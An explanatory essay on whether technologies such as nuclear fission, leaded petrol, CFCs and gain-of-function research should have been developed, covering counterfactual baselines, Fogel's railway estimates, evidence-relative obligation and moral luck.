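# Judging in hindsight whether a technology should have been developed

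## What the question asks, and the four technologies

Judging a technology in hindsight means asking whether people should have developed something they have already invented and used. The cases that come up most often are nuclear fission, leaded petrol, CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases) and gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities). People cite these cases as precedents in later disputes, including the current one about whether to halt AI development.

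The usual verdict, "it should not have been developed", is ambiguous. One speaker may mean the scientist who made the discovery, another the company that sold the product, and a third the government that left it on the market for decades. Two people can therefore appear to disagree about a technology when they are judging different decisions or comparing it with different alternatives.

### The four technologies

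Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, which releases energy and neutrons that can split further nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for it in Berlin in December 1938, while studying what uranium turns into when bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. The United States built fission bombs to win the Second World War and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Reactors began supplying electricity grids in 1954. Critics of fission cite the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the continuing danger of nuclear war, reactor accidents and radioactive waste. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimated that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours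 in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body (*Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running*). But their share of the world's electricity has fallen to 9% from a peak of 17.5% in 1996, according to figures cited by the anti-nuclear group WISE (2026).

Leaded petrol contains a small amount of tetraethyl lead, which stops engines "knocking", when part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Thomas Midgley and Charles Kettering of General Motors discovered this effect in 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The additive let engines get more work out of each litre of fuel. The chemical engineer Pitt concedes in *A Short History of Unintended Consequences* that it saved huge amounts of energy and was cheaper for the motorist. But lead is poisonous. Some workers who handled the additive died in 1924, and exhaust fumes exposed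 bystanders, including children, to lead. Governments began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for road vehicles. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

CFCs also came from Midgley, who introduced the first commercial one, Freon, in 1930. Refrigerators then used gases that were flammable or, like ammonia, toxic. CFCs were neither, and manufacturers later put them into fire extinguishers and spray cans as well. High in the atmosphere, however, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out CFCs, on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, reports the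 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic hole varies a lot from year to year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the pole.

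Unlike the other three, gain-of-function research is a class of experiments, with no product to sell. Biologists have altered microbes for decades, but the present dispute dates from 2011, when two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The infectious-disease centre CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, describes the aim as helping scientists to predict how viruses evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks. Opponents fear that an accident or a theft could start a pandemic, and some suspect that such work led to COVID-19, though investigators have not agreed on this. On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for gain-of-function research that it defines as dangerous. The American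 Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy's categories are broad and that shutting the work down will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

### Which step the verdict concerns

A technology passes through several stages, and at each one somebody could have acted differently. The stages are clearest for fission, because different people made the decisions and some of them left a record of approving one step and opposing the next.

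| Stage | The choice that people face | Fission |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether to study a question and publish the answer | Hahn and Strassmann's experiments, 1938 |
| Development | Whether to turn the knowledge into something that works | The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, 1942 to 1945; the first reactor, 1942 |
| Deployment | Whether to put it to use | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945; grid electricity, from 1954 |
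| Growth in use | Whether to make more of it or find new uses | The build-up of arsenals in the Cold War; the spread of power stations |
| Failure to withdraw | Whether to carry on once the harm is plain | The 12,187 warheads of January 2026 |

A judgement about one row does not settle the others. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for a source of energy or a weapon, and it would be odd to blame them for Hiroshima. The physicist Leo Szilard helped to persuade the US government to take up fission research in 1939 because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In July 1945 he organised a petition among the project's scientists against dropping the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. These positions were consistent, because he thought that the weapon was worth developing in 1939 and that using it in 1945 needed its own justification.

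Nuclear power stations need a separate judgement, though not an entirely independent one. A reactor that burns uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in bombs, so anyone judging civilian reactors has to decide how much of the weapons problem to attribute to them. Countries have also made different decisions about phasing out nuclear power. WISE records that Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, the same year China began building nine.

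Someone judging a technology may object to how its use grew without objecting to its invention. Pitt does not object to the invention of CFCs or their use in refrigerators, but he thinks it was a mistake to expand their use as manufacturers looked for new markets. He thinks removing CFCs from spray cans was correct, because spray cans release all their gas into the air. He doubts that governments needed to ban them from closed industrial refrigeration systems, where operators could have collected most of the gas and reused it. The evidence about spray cans does not support the much larger claim that the world should never have had CFCs.

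Withdrawal of a technology is seldom complete. The Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports a research team's projection that emissions from this use could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

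American rules on gain-of-function research make distinctions of this kind. The US government's policy prohibits federal funding for experiments that are meant to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, or that carry a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be severe. Work that only might have such a result can still receive funding after an independent body has reviewed it. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person on a list of concern. Privately funded experiments remain lawful for now, although the policy commits officials to looking at them. So although the government wants this research to stop everywhere, in practice it has decided who may pay for which experiments.

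### Who is being judged

In *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, Schatzberg (2014) discusses a colleague's study of the Eads Bridge, which James Eads built in St Louis in the nineteenth century. The colleague, Jack Brown, asks whether Eads was right to choose steel over iron and, separately, whether the city was right to back his design over a more conventional one that would almost certainly have been cheaper. Eads could have been right about steel even if the city was wrong to choose his design.

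The same division applies to all four technologies. With leaded petrol, the inventor could have reported his doubts or stopped work, companies chose this additive over others and sold it, and governments could have banned it. They differed in what they knew and in what they could do about it. People who had no part in the invention also made later decisions. In 1935 the German chemical company IG Farben obtained a licence to make tetraethyl lead, and Pitt credits the resulting high-octane fuel with much of the performance of the Luftwaffe's aircraft in the war. That licence has to be judged separately from the original sale to American drivers.

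Humanity is the hardest party to judge. When people say that humanity should never have developed nuclear weapons, they usually mean that the world would be safer if no state had them. That may well be true, but humanity as a whole made no decision in 1942, and no person or body could have made one on everyone's behalf. The claim describes a better outcome without identifying anyone who did wrong, and it is compatible with thinking that the American government had good reason to go ahead, given what it feared from Germany.

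### What the technology is compared with

Whether a technology did good or harm depends on what would have happened without it. The World Nuclear Association estimates that nuclear power has avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1970 if gas-fired power stations would otherwise have made the electricity, and 97.2 billion tonnes if coal-fired ones would have. The figure would be far smaller if the alternative were wind power or using less electricity.

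A judge can compare a technology with having nothing in its place or with a substitute. For leaded petrol, the first comparison is with petrol that has no additive, and the less efficient engines that go with it. For the second, Pitt argues that tetraethyl lead was so successful that it held back better refining methods, and that chemical engineers could have produced high-octane petrol without lead many decades before they did. The additive therefore has a real benefit to weigh against the poisoning if it is compared with ordinary petrol, but a much smaller one if it is compared with the fuel Pitt describes. The substitutes for CFCs in 1930 were flammable gases and ammonia, so CFCs start the comparison with an advantage.

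The remaining possibility is that the same technology arrives later. An atomic bomb that first worked in 1950 would have come too late for the war for which the United States built it, and different governments, with different fears, would have been in power. Historians of fission can consider whether that would have been better, but this is a separate question from whether the world would be better with no bomb.

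People often choose the comparison without noticing, and the choice can settle the argument. Schatzberg's example is Ralph Nader's attack on the American car industry in 1965. The industry replied that cars had become much safer over the previous decades, which was true in deaths per mile. Nader answered that the proper comparison was with the cars engineers could already have built, and he used existing safety research to show how much safer those would have been. Schatzberg sides with Nader, arguing that measuring a technology only against its own past treats the present as the best of all possible worlds.

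A substitute is more convincing when someone at the time had it working. Schatzberg studied why aircraft makers gave up wood for metal in the 1930s. He had a real alternative to point to, because a few firms kept developing wooden aircraft, and the wooden de Havilland Mosquito became one of the most successful combat aircraft of the Second World War.

### Before the outcome, after it, and without it

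A decision can be judged ex ante, by what people knew when they made it, or ex post, by what they learned afterwards. Suppose a walker reads a forecast of a dry day, leaves the raincoat at home and gets soaked. Leaving the coat was sensible ex ante but a mistake ex post, and both judgments are true. Similarly, CFCs had no known hazard in 1930 but later turned out to damage the ozone layer.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Schatzberg's example is the claim that slavery in the United States would have disappeared even without the Civil War. Nobody can observe that world, but evidence still bears on the claim. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found strong signs that slavery would have stayed profitable in the South, which counts against the claim. Schatzberg accepts that such conclusions are far less certain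 than conclusions about what did happen. Historians can hardly avoid them, though, because saying that one event caused another implies that the second would not have happened without the first. Saying that leaded petrol did more harm than good also implies a claim about a world without it.

People take one of four views on how to judge past technologies. On the results view, people should have developed a technology if the world went better with it than it would have without it. On the evidence view, a decision was right or wrong depending on what the deciders knew, or could have found out, at the time. On the inevitability view, one developer's choice changed little because somebody else would soon have developed the technology anyway. On the sceptical view, no overall verdict is possible because nobody can know what the world would have been like without the technology.

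## The view that results decide

On the results view, a technology should be judged by what it did to people. Lead from exhaust fumes harmed children just as much if the seller believed the additive was safe, and a CFC refrigerator kept a family's food just as fresh if Midgley cared only about money. People who ask whether a technology should have been developed usually want to know whether the world is better or worse for having it, which doesn't depend on the makers' motives or ignorance.

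Defenders can add that rival views also depend on results, since evidence about a chemical matters only because it helps people predict its effects. Nobody would care what an inventor could have known about a substance that never affected anyone. The view also does not require blaming anyone. Someone can hold that CFCs in spray cans did more harm than good and still think nobody in the 1940s deserved criticism for them.

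### Comparing two worlds

A judge who takes this view first chooses the moment at which the imagined history departs from the real one, for example 1923, when leaded petrol went on sale. The judge then describes the most likely world after that change, including whatever people would have used instead, and puts a value on the difference between the two worlds. The last step is to repeat the sum with other plausible alternatives and see how far the answer moves. As a formula:

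V = W(actual) − W(baseline)

W stands for how well people's lives go in total, benefits less harms, and the baseline is the imagined world without the technology. If V is above zero, people should have developed the technology. A judge who is unsure which baseline is right can give each one a probability and subtract the average:

V = W(actual) − [p₁ × W(baseline 1) + p₂ × W(baseline 2) + …]

Suppose a technology brought people benefits worth 100. If nothing would have taken its place, V is 100. If a substitute would have brought benefits worth 110, V is −10, and the world would have been better off without the technology, even though it was useful. If the two baselines are equally likely, V is the average of the two values, 45.

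### What railways were worth

Economic historians have used this method on railways more than on anything else. In the 1950s most of them thought that railways had been indispensable to American growth, largely because railways had taken most of the freight from canals and rivers. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel (1962) replied that this shift in freight proved little. He imagined a Chicago merchant who makes nine cents' profit on a bushel of wheat. If rail is two cents a bushel cheaper than water, shipping by rail raises the merchant's profit by 22%, so all the wheat moves to rail, but the whole country saves only $3.3 million a year.

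Fogel measured what he called the social saving, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railways. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes it as a formula:

Social saving = (cost per unit without the technology − cost per unit with it) × quantity used with it

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

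Fogel began with the wheat, maize, beef and pork shipped from the Midwest to the cities of the East and South in 1890, about 15.7 million tons. He found that boats charged much less than trains per ton-mile, though water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail. On freight charges alone, the country would have saved $38 million by doing without railways.

Freight charges left out much of the cost of using water, so Fogel added the missing items. Boats lost more cargo ($6 million), and dockers had to shift goods between vessels ($16 million). Wagons would have had to serve the cities that had no waterway ($20 million), and taxpayers had paid part of the cost of building canals and improving rivers ($18 million). Time was the hardest item, since boats were slow and ice closed the northern routes for about five months a year. Fogel reasoned that merchants could have made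 up for this by keeping half a year's supply in eastern warehouses, at a cost of $48 million in interest and storage. With these items, the loss of $38 million became a saving of $70 million, roughly 0.6% of the country's gross national product (GNP) of $12 billion.

In his 1964 book Fogel added the shorter trips from farms to Midwestern markets, where railways mostly replaced wagons. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) describes his method. He assumed that without railways farmers would have abandoned all land more than 40 miles from a navigable waterway, and he counted its whole annual rent, $154 million, as lost. Higher transport costs for the remaining land added $94 million, and a revised estimate for the long-distance trade added $73 million. The total was $321 million, or 2.7% of GNP. A rough extension to all other freight, but not to passengers,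 raised it to at most 4.7%.

Fogel also asked what Americans would have built instead of railways. Using maps of the terrain, he laid out 37 new canals, 5,000 miles in all, which he thought would have recovered 30% of the loss on the shorter trips. He concluded that railways were useful but that American growth had not depended on them.

The economic historian Lance Davis praises Fogel for choosing assumptions that worked against this conclusion. Fogel assumed that shippers without railways would send the same goods to the same places, although they would have adapted, and that canal freight would not get cheaper as traffic grew. But Davis also points out that Fogel proposed a mathematical model to find the cheapest routes with and without railways, never solved it, and relied on what he assumed the solution would be.

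### How the critics moved the baseline

Fogel's estimate of the railroads' benefit was small mostly because he compared them with canals. He calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the extra cost of the long-distance farm trade alone would have exceeded a third of GNP, more than fifty times his figure for the same trade with boats.

Leunig collects other economists' objections, including that Fogel's estimate was too high. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton pointed out that people use less transport when it costs more, so nobody would have paid the full extra cost of moving everything. Fogel accepted this, and found that a more realistic assumption cut his figure for farm goods by 28%. The overestimate grows with the size of the improvement. In Leunig's example, where a technology cuts a price to a tenth, the real gain to consumers is only about a quarter of the social saving.

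Other critics thought the estimate too low. Peter McClelland doubted that canals could have carried so much more freight at the same cost. Paul David argued that cheap transport had let other industries grow large and efficient, and that these gains might be worth ten times the social saving, though he named no such industry. Albert Fishlow used Fogel's method with different data and got about twice Fogel's figure.

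More recent work has also raised the estimate of the railways' benefit. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how much farmland in each county gained in value as railways gave it cheaper access to markets. They calculate that without railways, American farmland would have lost 64% of its value, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.4% of GNP. The extra canals Fogel proposed would have prevented only 13% of that loss.

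*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) adds manufacturing to the estimate of what railways were worth. Many factories were smaller than they should have been, for reasons such as difficulty in borrowing, so each extra dollar they spent on workers and materials produced more than a dollar of goods. When railways led them to expand, the country gained more than it saved on freight. Fogel's figure would be the most railways could have been worth, as he thought, only if the rest of the economy was already efficient.

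| What the world without railways is like | Loss in 1890 | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Wagons carry the long-distance farm trade | Over 33% | Fogel |
| Mostly boats carry the long-distance farm trade | 0.6% | Fogel |
| Boats and wagons carry all farm goods | 2.7% | Fogel |
| Boats and wagons carry all freight | 4.7% at most | Fogel |
| Farmland loses value as markets become harder to reach | 3.4% | Donaldson and Hornbeck |
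| Factories shrink as well, with the same population | About 8% | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |
| Factories shrink, and fewer people live in the country | 27% | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |

Railways brought an economic gain against every one of these baselines, so that verdict is secure. It is much less certain that the economy could have managed nearly as well without them, because Fogel's conclusion depends on how well canals would have served and on which effects count. The table also includes only benefits. Fogel was measuring the cost of freight, so he left out train crashes and the Native Americans who lost their land as the lines moved west, and a full verdict on railways would have to include them. A change of baseline could reverse the verdict on a technology whose benefits and harms are closer in size. That may be true of leaded petrol, which later economists have put through cost-benefit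 studies.

The verdict also depends on when we count the effects. Leunig reports an estimate that steam engines were worth only about 0.2% of Britain's national income in 1800, when few were in use. He expects a later date would give a much larger figure. Harms can also appear late. A judge who added up the effects of CFCs in 1960 would have found almost nothing but benefits.

### Tests for an imagined history

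Nobody can observe the world without the technology, so a judge needs a way to tell a good description of that world from a convenient one. Tetlock and Belkin (1996) propose six tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. Fogel's work on railways illustrates them.

- Say exactly what changes and which outcome it should affect. Fogel does this well: he removes the railways and asks what freight would have cost in 1890.
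- Make sure that the assumptions fit together. Fogel's do not quite, because he keeps the same cargo although some of the farms that produced it depended on a railway. He accepted the error because it made railways look more valuable.
- Rewrite as little history as possible. A United States with no railways in 1890 is a very large rewrite.
- Stay consistent with well-established theory. Fogel's merchants choose the cheapest route, as economists would expect.
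- Stay consistent with well-established statistical patterns. Boyd and Walton's objection belongs here, since records show that people travel less when fares rise.
- Look for consequences that one can check in the real world. If waterways were a good substitute, railways should have helped waterside counties least, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that they did.

Fogel's failure on the smallest-rewrite test matters little, because he wanted to measure what railways were worth and did not need to explain how Americans might have come to do without them. Someone who says that people should not have developed a technology does need such an explanation, which must identify a decision that somebody could really have made differently.

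Tetlock, Lebow and Parker (2006), in *Unmaking the West*, trace the smallest-rewrite rule to the sociologist Max Weber in 1906. They also asked their contributors how far beyond a hypothetical change it was prudent to project, and whether later events might have returned history to its old course. The book's example is the rise of Western Europe to world power. Its contributors found many small changes before about 1500 that could have prevented that rise, but almost none after 1800.

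Lynch (2015), in *Thresholds of Change*, similarly asks whether a change in technology could really have happened and whether it would have lasted. His example is whether twentieth-century chemists could have set out to design harmless chemicals instead of looking for safe doses of toxic ones. He thinks they could have, because cancer researchers and geneticists at the time were already arguing that some substances had no safe dose. But manufacturers paid for most research on toxicity and resisted regulation, so he doubts the change would have lasted without public pressure and other sources of funding.

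A description gets weaker the further it runs from the original change, because each step adds uncertainty. For example, the retailer Sears had a 786-page mail-order catalogue by 1897 and needed railways to deliver the goods, so without railways it would have stayed small. Without big firms like Sears, the United States might not have become the leading economic power, and without that the twentieth century would have gone differently. Suppose that each of these three steps is 80% likely if the one before it holds. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With ten such steps it falls to 11%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people are poor at noticing how these uncertainties compound, so a detailed story can seem more convincing as it becomes less likely.

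Fogel's estimate is fairly solid because it has few steps. He imagines the railways gone, sends the goods another way, and calculates the cost. But a calculation with few steps can miss the largest effects, as David complained. The results view therefore works best for technologies whose effects are direct and easy to count. It has more trouble with something like the atomic bomb, whose main effects, good or bad, are the wars it may have caused or prevented.

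### Who gains and who loses

A total also doesn't show how a technology's effects are shared out. Schatzberg argues that when someone calls a technology efficient, historians should ask for whom. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the owners of the railways received only 7% of the gain to society. But towns on rivers could lose, because railways let competitors reach customers who had once had little choice. The 27% in the table measures a loss to the national economy, not to workers. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that workers would have been just as well off without railways, because fewer of them would have lived in the United States.

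The formula can take account of this if the judge compares the two worlds person by person and gives some people's gains and losses more weight:

V = sum over all people of [weight × (wellbeing with the technology − wellbeing without it)]

A judge might give extra weight to harms that fall on the poor, or on people who never agreed to the risk, such as the children who breathed lead from other people's cars. But the judge cannot work out the right weights from the results alone. Two people could agree on every effect of leaded petrol and still reach opposite verdicts because one of them gives more weight to a child's injury relative to a driver's cheaper fuel. They would have to settle that by arguing about fairness. Some economists avoid weights by asking whether the winners could have compensated the losers and still come out ahead, but a technology can pass this test even if the losers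 are never compensated.

Reckless decisions that happen to turn out well are also a problem for the view. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether its solvent was poisonous. It was, and Lynch puts the deaths at 105. If the solvent had been harmless and the medicine had cured thousands, the company would have acted with the same disregard for its customers, but on the results view it would have been right to sell the medicine.

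A defender could accept this and say that the verdict concerns the medicine, while the company's conduct needs a separate judgement. That is consistent, but then results do not settle everything people want to know when they ask whether somebody should have gone ahead. The defender could instead say that selling untested medicines is wrong because, over many cases, it kills more people than it saves. This is a better answer, but it judges the decision by its likely results rather than its actual ones, and the company could have found out the likely results before it sold any of the medicine.

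## The view that what could have been known decides, and moral luck

On the evidence view, the company behind Elixir Sulfanilamide was wrong to sell it untested, and would have been wrong even if the solvent had been harmless. It also means that people who took proper care but were unlucky are not to blame. Its defenders argue that nobody can follow the rule "do whatever will turn out best", because nobody knows in advance how things will turn out.

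### A drug that the doctor knows is not the best

The best-known argument for the evidence view uses a medical example that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Donald Regan had introduced the structure of the example in 1980. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) sets out a numerical version by another philosopher, Michael Zimmerman.

A doctor called Jill has a patient, John, with a minor but troublesome skin complaint that will become permanent without treatment. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell from her evidence which is which. Zimmerman gives a complete cure a value of 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100. A drug's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For drug A it is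 (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25.

| Option | What Jill's evidence supports | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Even chances of complete cure and death | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure for certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Even chances of complete cure and death | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness for certain | 0 | 0 |

Drug A is in fact the cure, so on the results view Jill ought to prescribe it. But by doing so she would risk John's life to clear up a rash. With these values, A has a higher expected value than B only if Jill is more than 93% sure that A is the cure.

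The example is unusual because Jill knows that B is not the best drug, since she is certain that either A or C would do more for John. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of Zimmerman's 2014 book of that name, compares her with a doctor who does not know whether penicillin will cure a patient's mild illness or poison the patient, and so withholds it. If penicillin would have worked, the doctor's choice was wrong on the results view, but the doctor did not know that and was still trying to do what was best. Jill, however, is right to choose B even though she is not trying to pick the best drug.

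In his earlier book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman starts from the idea that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe B. But if the results view were true, Jill would know that prescribing B was wrong. Zimmerman concludes that the results view cannot be right about what she ought to do, and that people ought to choose the option that is best in light of their evidence.

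A supporter of the results view can reject the starting point by arguing that a conscientious person might knowingly do a small wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that this reply is possible, but points out that it would be odd for Jill to think "I know this is wrong" as she hands over the safe drug.

Smith objects that the same argument can defeat Zimmerman's own view. Her example is Harry, a doctor who can leave a patient's tremor untreated or give one of two treatments. Any of the three might end the tremor. If Harry does nothing, the patient might lose the use of a foot. With either treatment, the patient might lose the use of a hand, which is much worse. Harry cannot estimate the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor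 would still do nothing, to avoid the worst outcomes. Harry would then knowingly do what is wrong on Zimmerman's view. Zimmerman responded in 2014 by counting only the evidence that a person has used.

Smith agrees that B is the wise choice for Jill, but her objection weakens Zimmerman's claim that only one sense of "ought" matters here. The way people give advice suggests that at least two do. If Jill could call a chemist who knew which drug was which, the chemist should tell her to use A. A person judging a technology in hindsight is in the chemist's position. "They should not have put CFCs in spray cans" is good advice that comes decades too late, and someone can give it without criticising people who had no such adviser.

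### What people believed and what they could have learned

"What they knew at the time" can mean what they believed or what their evidence supported. Zimmerman separates the two with another version of the case, in which drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and her evidence points to C. The philosopher W. D. Ross came to think that people ought to do whatever they believe is best. One of his arguments was that we blame people only for failing to do what they think best, and do not blame a careful doctor whose treatment fails. Zimmerman answers that this confuses whether an act is wrong with whether the person is to blame for it, because a person can do something wrong and have a good excuse.

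A developer's belief that a technology is safe is too weak a standard for judging the decision to develop it. A manufacturer that badly wants a product to be safe may sincerely believe that it is, even when its own tests suggest otherwise. Judging by the evidence the manufacturer had avoids this problem, but a company can keep that evidence favourable by never running the tests.

Suppose that a new product would bring the public benefits worth 20, but there is a 1% chance that it is poisonous and would do harm worth 1,000. The expected value of selling it is (0.99 × 20) − (0.01 × 1,000) = 9.8, so on this evidence the company should sell. Now suppose that a test costing 2 would reveal for certain whether the product is poisonous. If the company tests first and sells only a safe product, the expected value is (0.99 × 20) − 2 = 17.8. A company that sells without testing has made a reasonable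 bet given what it knows, but it has still done worse than it should have, because it could have learned more at a cost of 2.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe the company's failure to test. Zimmerman holds that a person's obligations depend on the evidence they have now, and that looking for more evidence can change them. He can add that people are often obliged to look. His reviewer thinks this is backwards, because people investigate to discover what they already ought to do. If someone borrows a book, promises to return it and forgets all about it, the owner still has a right to the book. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) also objects to tying obligations to present evidence. In practice both sides will criticise the company. Supporters of the evidence view can do so because they count what decision-makers could have found out as well as what they knew.

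### Culpable ignorance

Ignorance usually excuses people, but not if it is culpable, meaning their own fault. Ignorance is culpable only if the deciders had some reason to suspect a problem and a practical way to check, did not check, and would probably have discovered the danger if they had. A company that skips a toxicity test on a new gas is careless. But if the gas is harmless to breathe and does its damage high in the atmosphere, the test would not have revealed the danger, so the company's carelessness does not explain its ignorance.

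How much checking people owe depends on what is at stake and what a check would cost. In the example above, the test is worth running at any price up to 10, because without it the company risks a loss of 1,000. If the possible loss were only 10, the test would be worth at most 0.1. A company planning to spread a chemical through the air of every city therefore owes the public far more research than one making a few hundred machines.

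The fault in culpable ignorance often lies in an earlier decision. Nagel's *Moral Luck*, a paper from the 1970s, describes a lorry driver who has not had the brakes checked recently and cannot stop in time when a child runs into the road. The driver may do everything possible at that moment, but was wrong to skip the check. A company can be at fault in the same way when its managers honestly do not know about a danger because their predecessors closed the laboratory. Avoiding a test for fear of the result is worse, because someone already suspected the answer.

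People can also be ignorant about what matters. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners and sincerely believes that their suffering counts for nothing. If the evidence available to everybody shows that suffering matters, the doctor's belief is no defence. A company likewise could not defend itself by saying that it knew its fumes would harm children but sincerely thought this unimportant.

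### Moral luck

The evidence view implies that two people who take the same risk for the same reasons deserve the same verdict, whatever happens next. Immanuel Kant similarly thought that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck stops it from achieving anything. But if two people drive through red lights equally recklessly and one of them kills a pedestrian, most people blame that driver much more, although neither driver had any control over where the pedestrian was. Nagel calls it moral luck when we still judge people for something that depended on factors beyond their control.

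Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck that affect how we judge people:

- Luck in results, as with the two drivers. The makers of CFCs had good luck as well as bad, since, as the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out, they would have destroyed far more ozone if they had used bromine instead of chlorine.
- Luck in circumstances. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if he had moved to Argentina in 1930.
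- Luck in character, since nobody chooses to be born with a cold or an envious temperament.
- Luck in causes, meaning the earlier events that shaped a person's choices. This is the old problem of free will.

Each of the four kinds of luck seems to undermine blame, and if we set aside everything they affect, almost nothing is left to judge a person for. Luck can affect even a private decision, because a coughing fit can interrupt it, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg observed. Nagel concludes that the problem may have no solution. We cannot stop blaming people for what they do not control, even though we cannot believe they are to blame for it.

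Nagel also challenges the evidence view directly. He thinks that a decision made sensibly under uncertainty can still deserve reproach if it turns out badly. His example is the Decembrists, Russian rebels who persuaded the troops under their command to rise against the tsar in 1825. In his view they would be heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments that their soldiers suffered. He accepts that we can also assess the decision by what the rebels could have known, but he does not think that this settles the matter.

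Nagel argues that people can see in advance that the verdict will depend on results. Someone who leaves a baby in a running bath and rushes back upstairs already knows that leaving it was awful if the baby has drowned and merely careless if it has not. Because the verdict was conditional from the start, it does not come from a change of mood once the result is known. But Nagel thinks some acts are so bad or so risky that no success could justify them.

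For negligence, he suggests that blame is roughly the product of a person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This correctly assigns no blame to a faultless driver. But taken literally, it also assigns none to a drunk driver who gets home safely, so the formula needs to count the risk itself as bad, as well as the outcome.

Bernard Williams, whose paper prompted Nagel's, was interested in how people see their own choices. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to live as an artist and cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, and that the kind of failure matters. If the painter injures his hand and never paints again, he will never find out whether he was right. If he paints and his work is poor, the project itself has failed, and he has nothing to justify leaving his family.

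This distinction is useful for judging technologies. A government that abandons a reactor programme because a war has emptied the treasury learns nothing about whether the programme was a mistake, but it would learn a good deal if the reactors leaked. Williams's example of the painter is a weak guide, though, to whether the choice was morally right. Nagel objects that success may determine how the painter feels about his life without justifying his choice to his family. People harmed by a successful technology could likewise object that its success does not justify the choice to them.

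### Agent-regret

Williams also described a feeling he called agent-regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, explains it as distress at the bad consequences of something for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. In Williams's example, a careful lorry driver hits a child who has run into the road. The driver feels differently from a passenger who saw the accident from the same cab. Friends will rightly say that it was not the driver's fault, but they would think something was wrong with a driver who accepted this too quickly.

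Williams suggested a way to tell agent-regret from a spectator's regret. If the driver's unease would vanish on hearing that an insurer had paid the family, the driver sees the accident as an outsider would. Someone who feels agent-regret wants to do something for the family personally. Sussman asks whether agent-regret is rational at all, given that the driver did nothing wrong. Williams thought it would be mad to define a rational person as one who never felt it.

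An inventor whose product unforeseeably killed people might feel agent-regret for the rest of their life and spend a fortune helping the victims. That would be decent, but it would not be an admission of wrongdoing, so historians should be careful about using an inventor's later remorse as evidence that the inventor acted wrongly.

### Does luck change how much blame a person deserves?

Zimmerman answers that luck changes how much a person is responsible for, but not how blameworthy the person is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, he accepts that a successful murderer is responsible for a death and that someone who tries and fails is not, but holds that the two can be equally blameworthy. Likewise, the driver who killed the pedestrian is responsible for a death but is no worse a person than the driver who got home.

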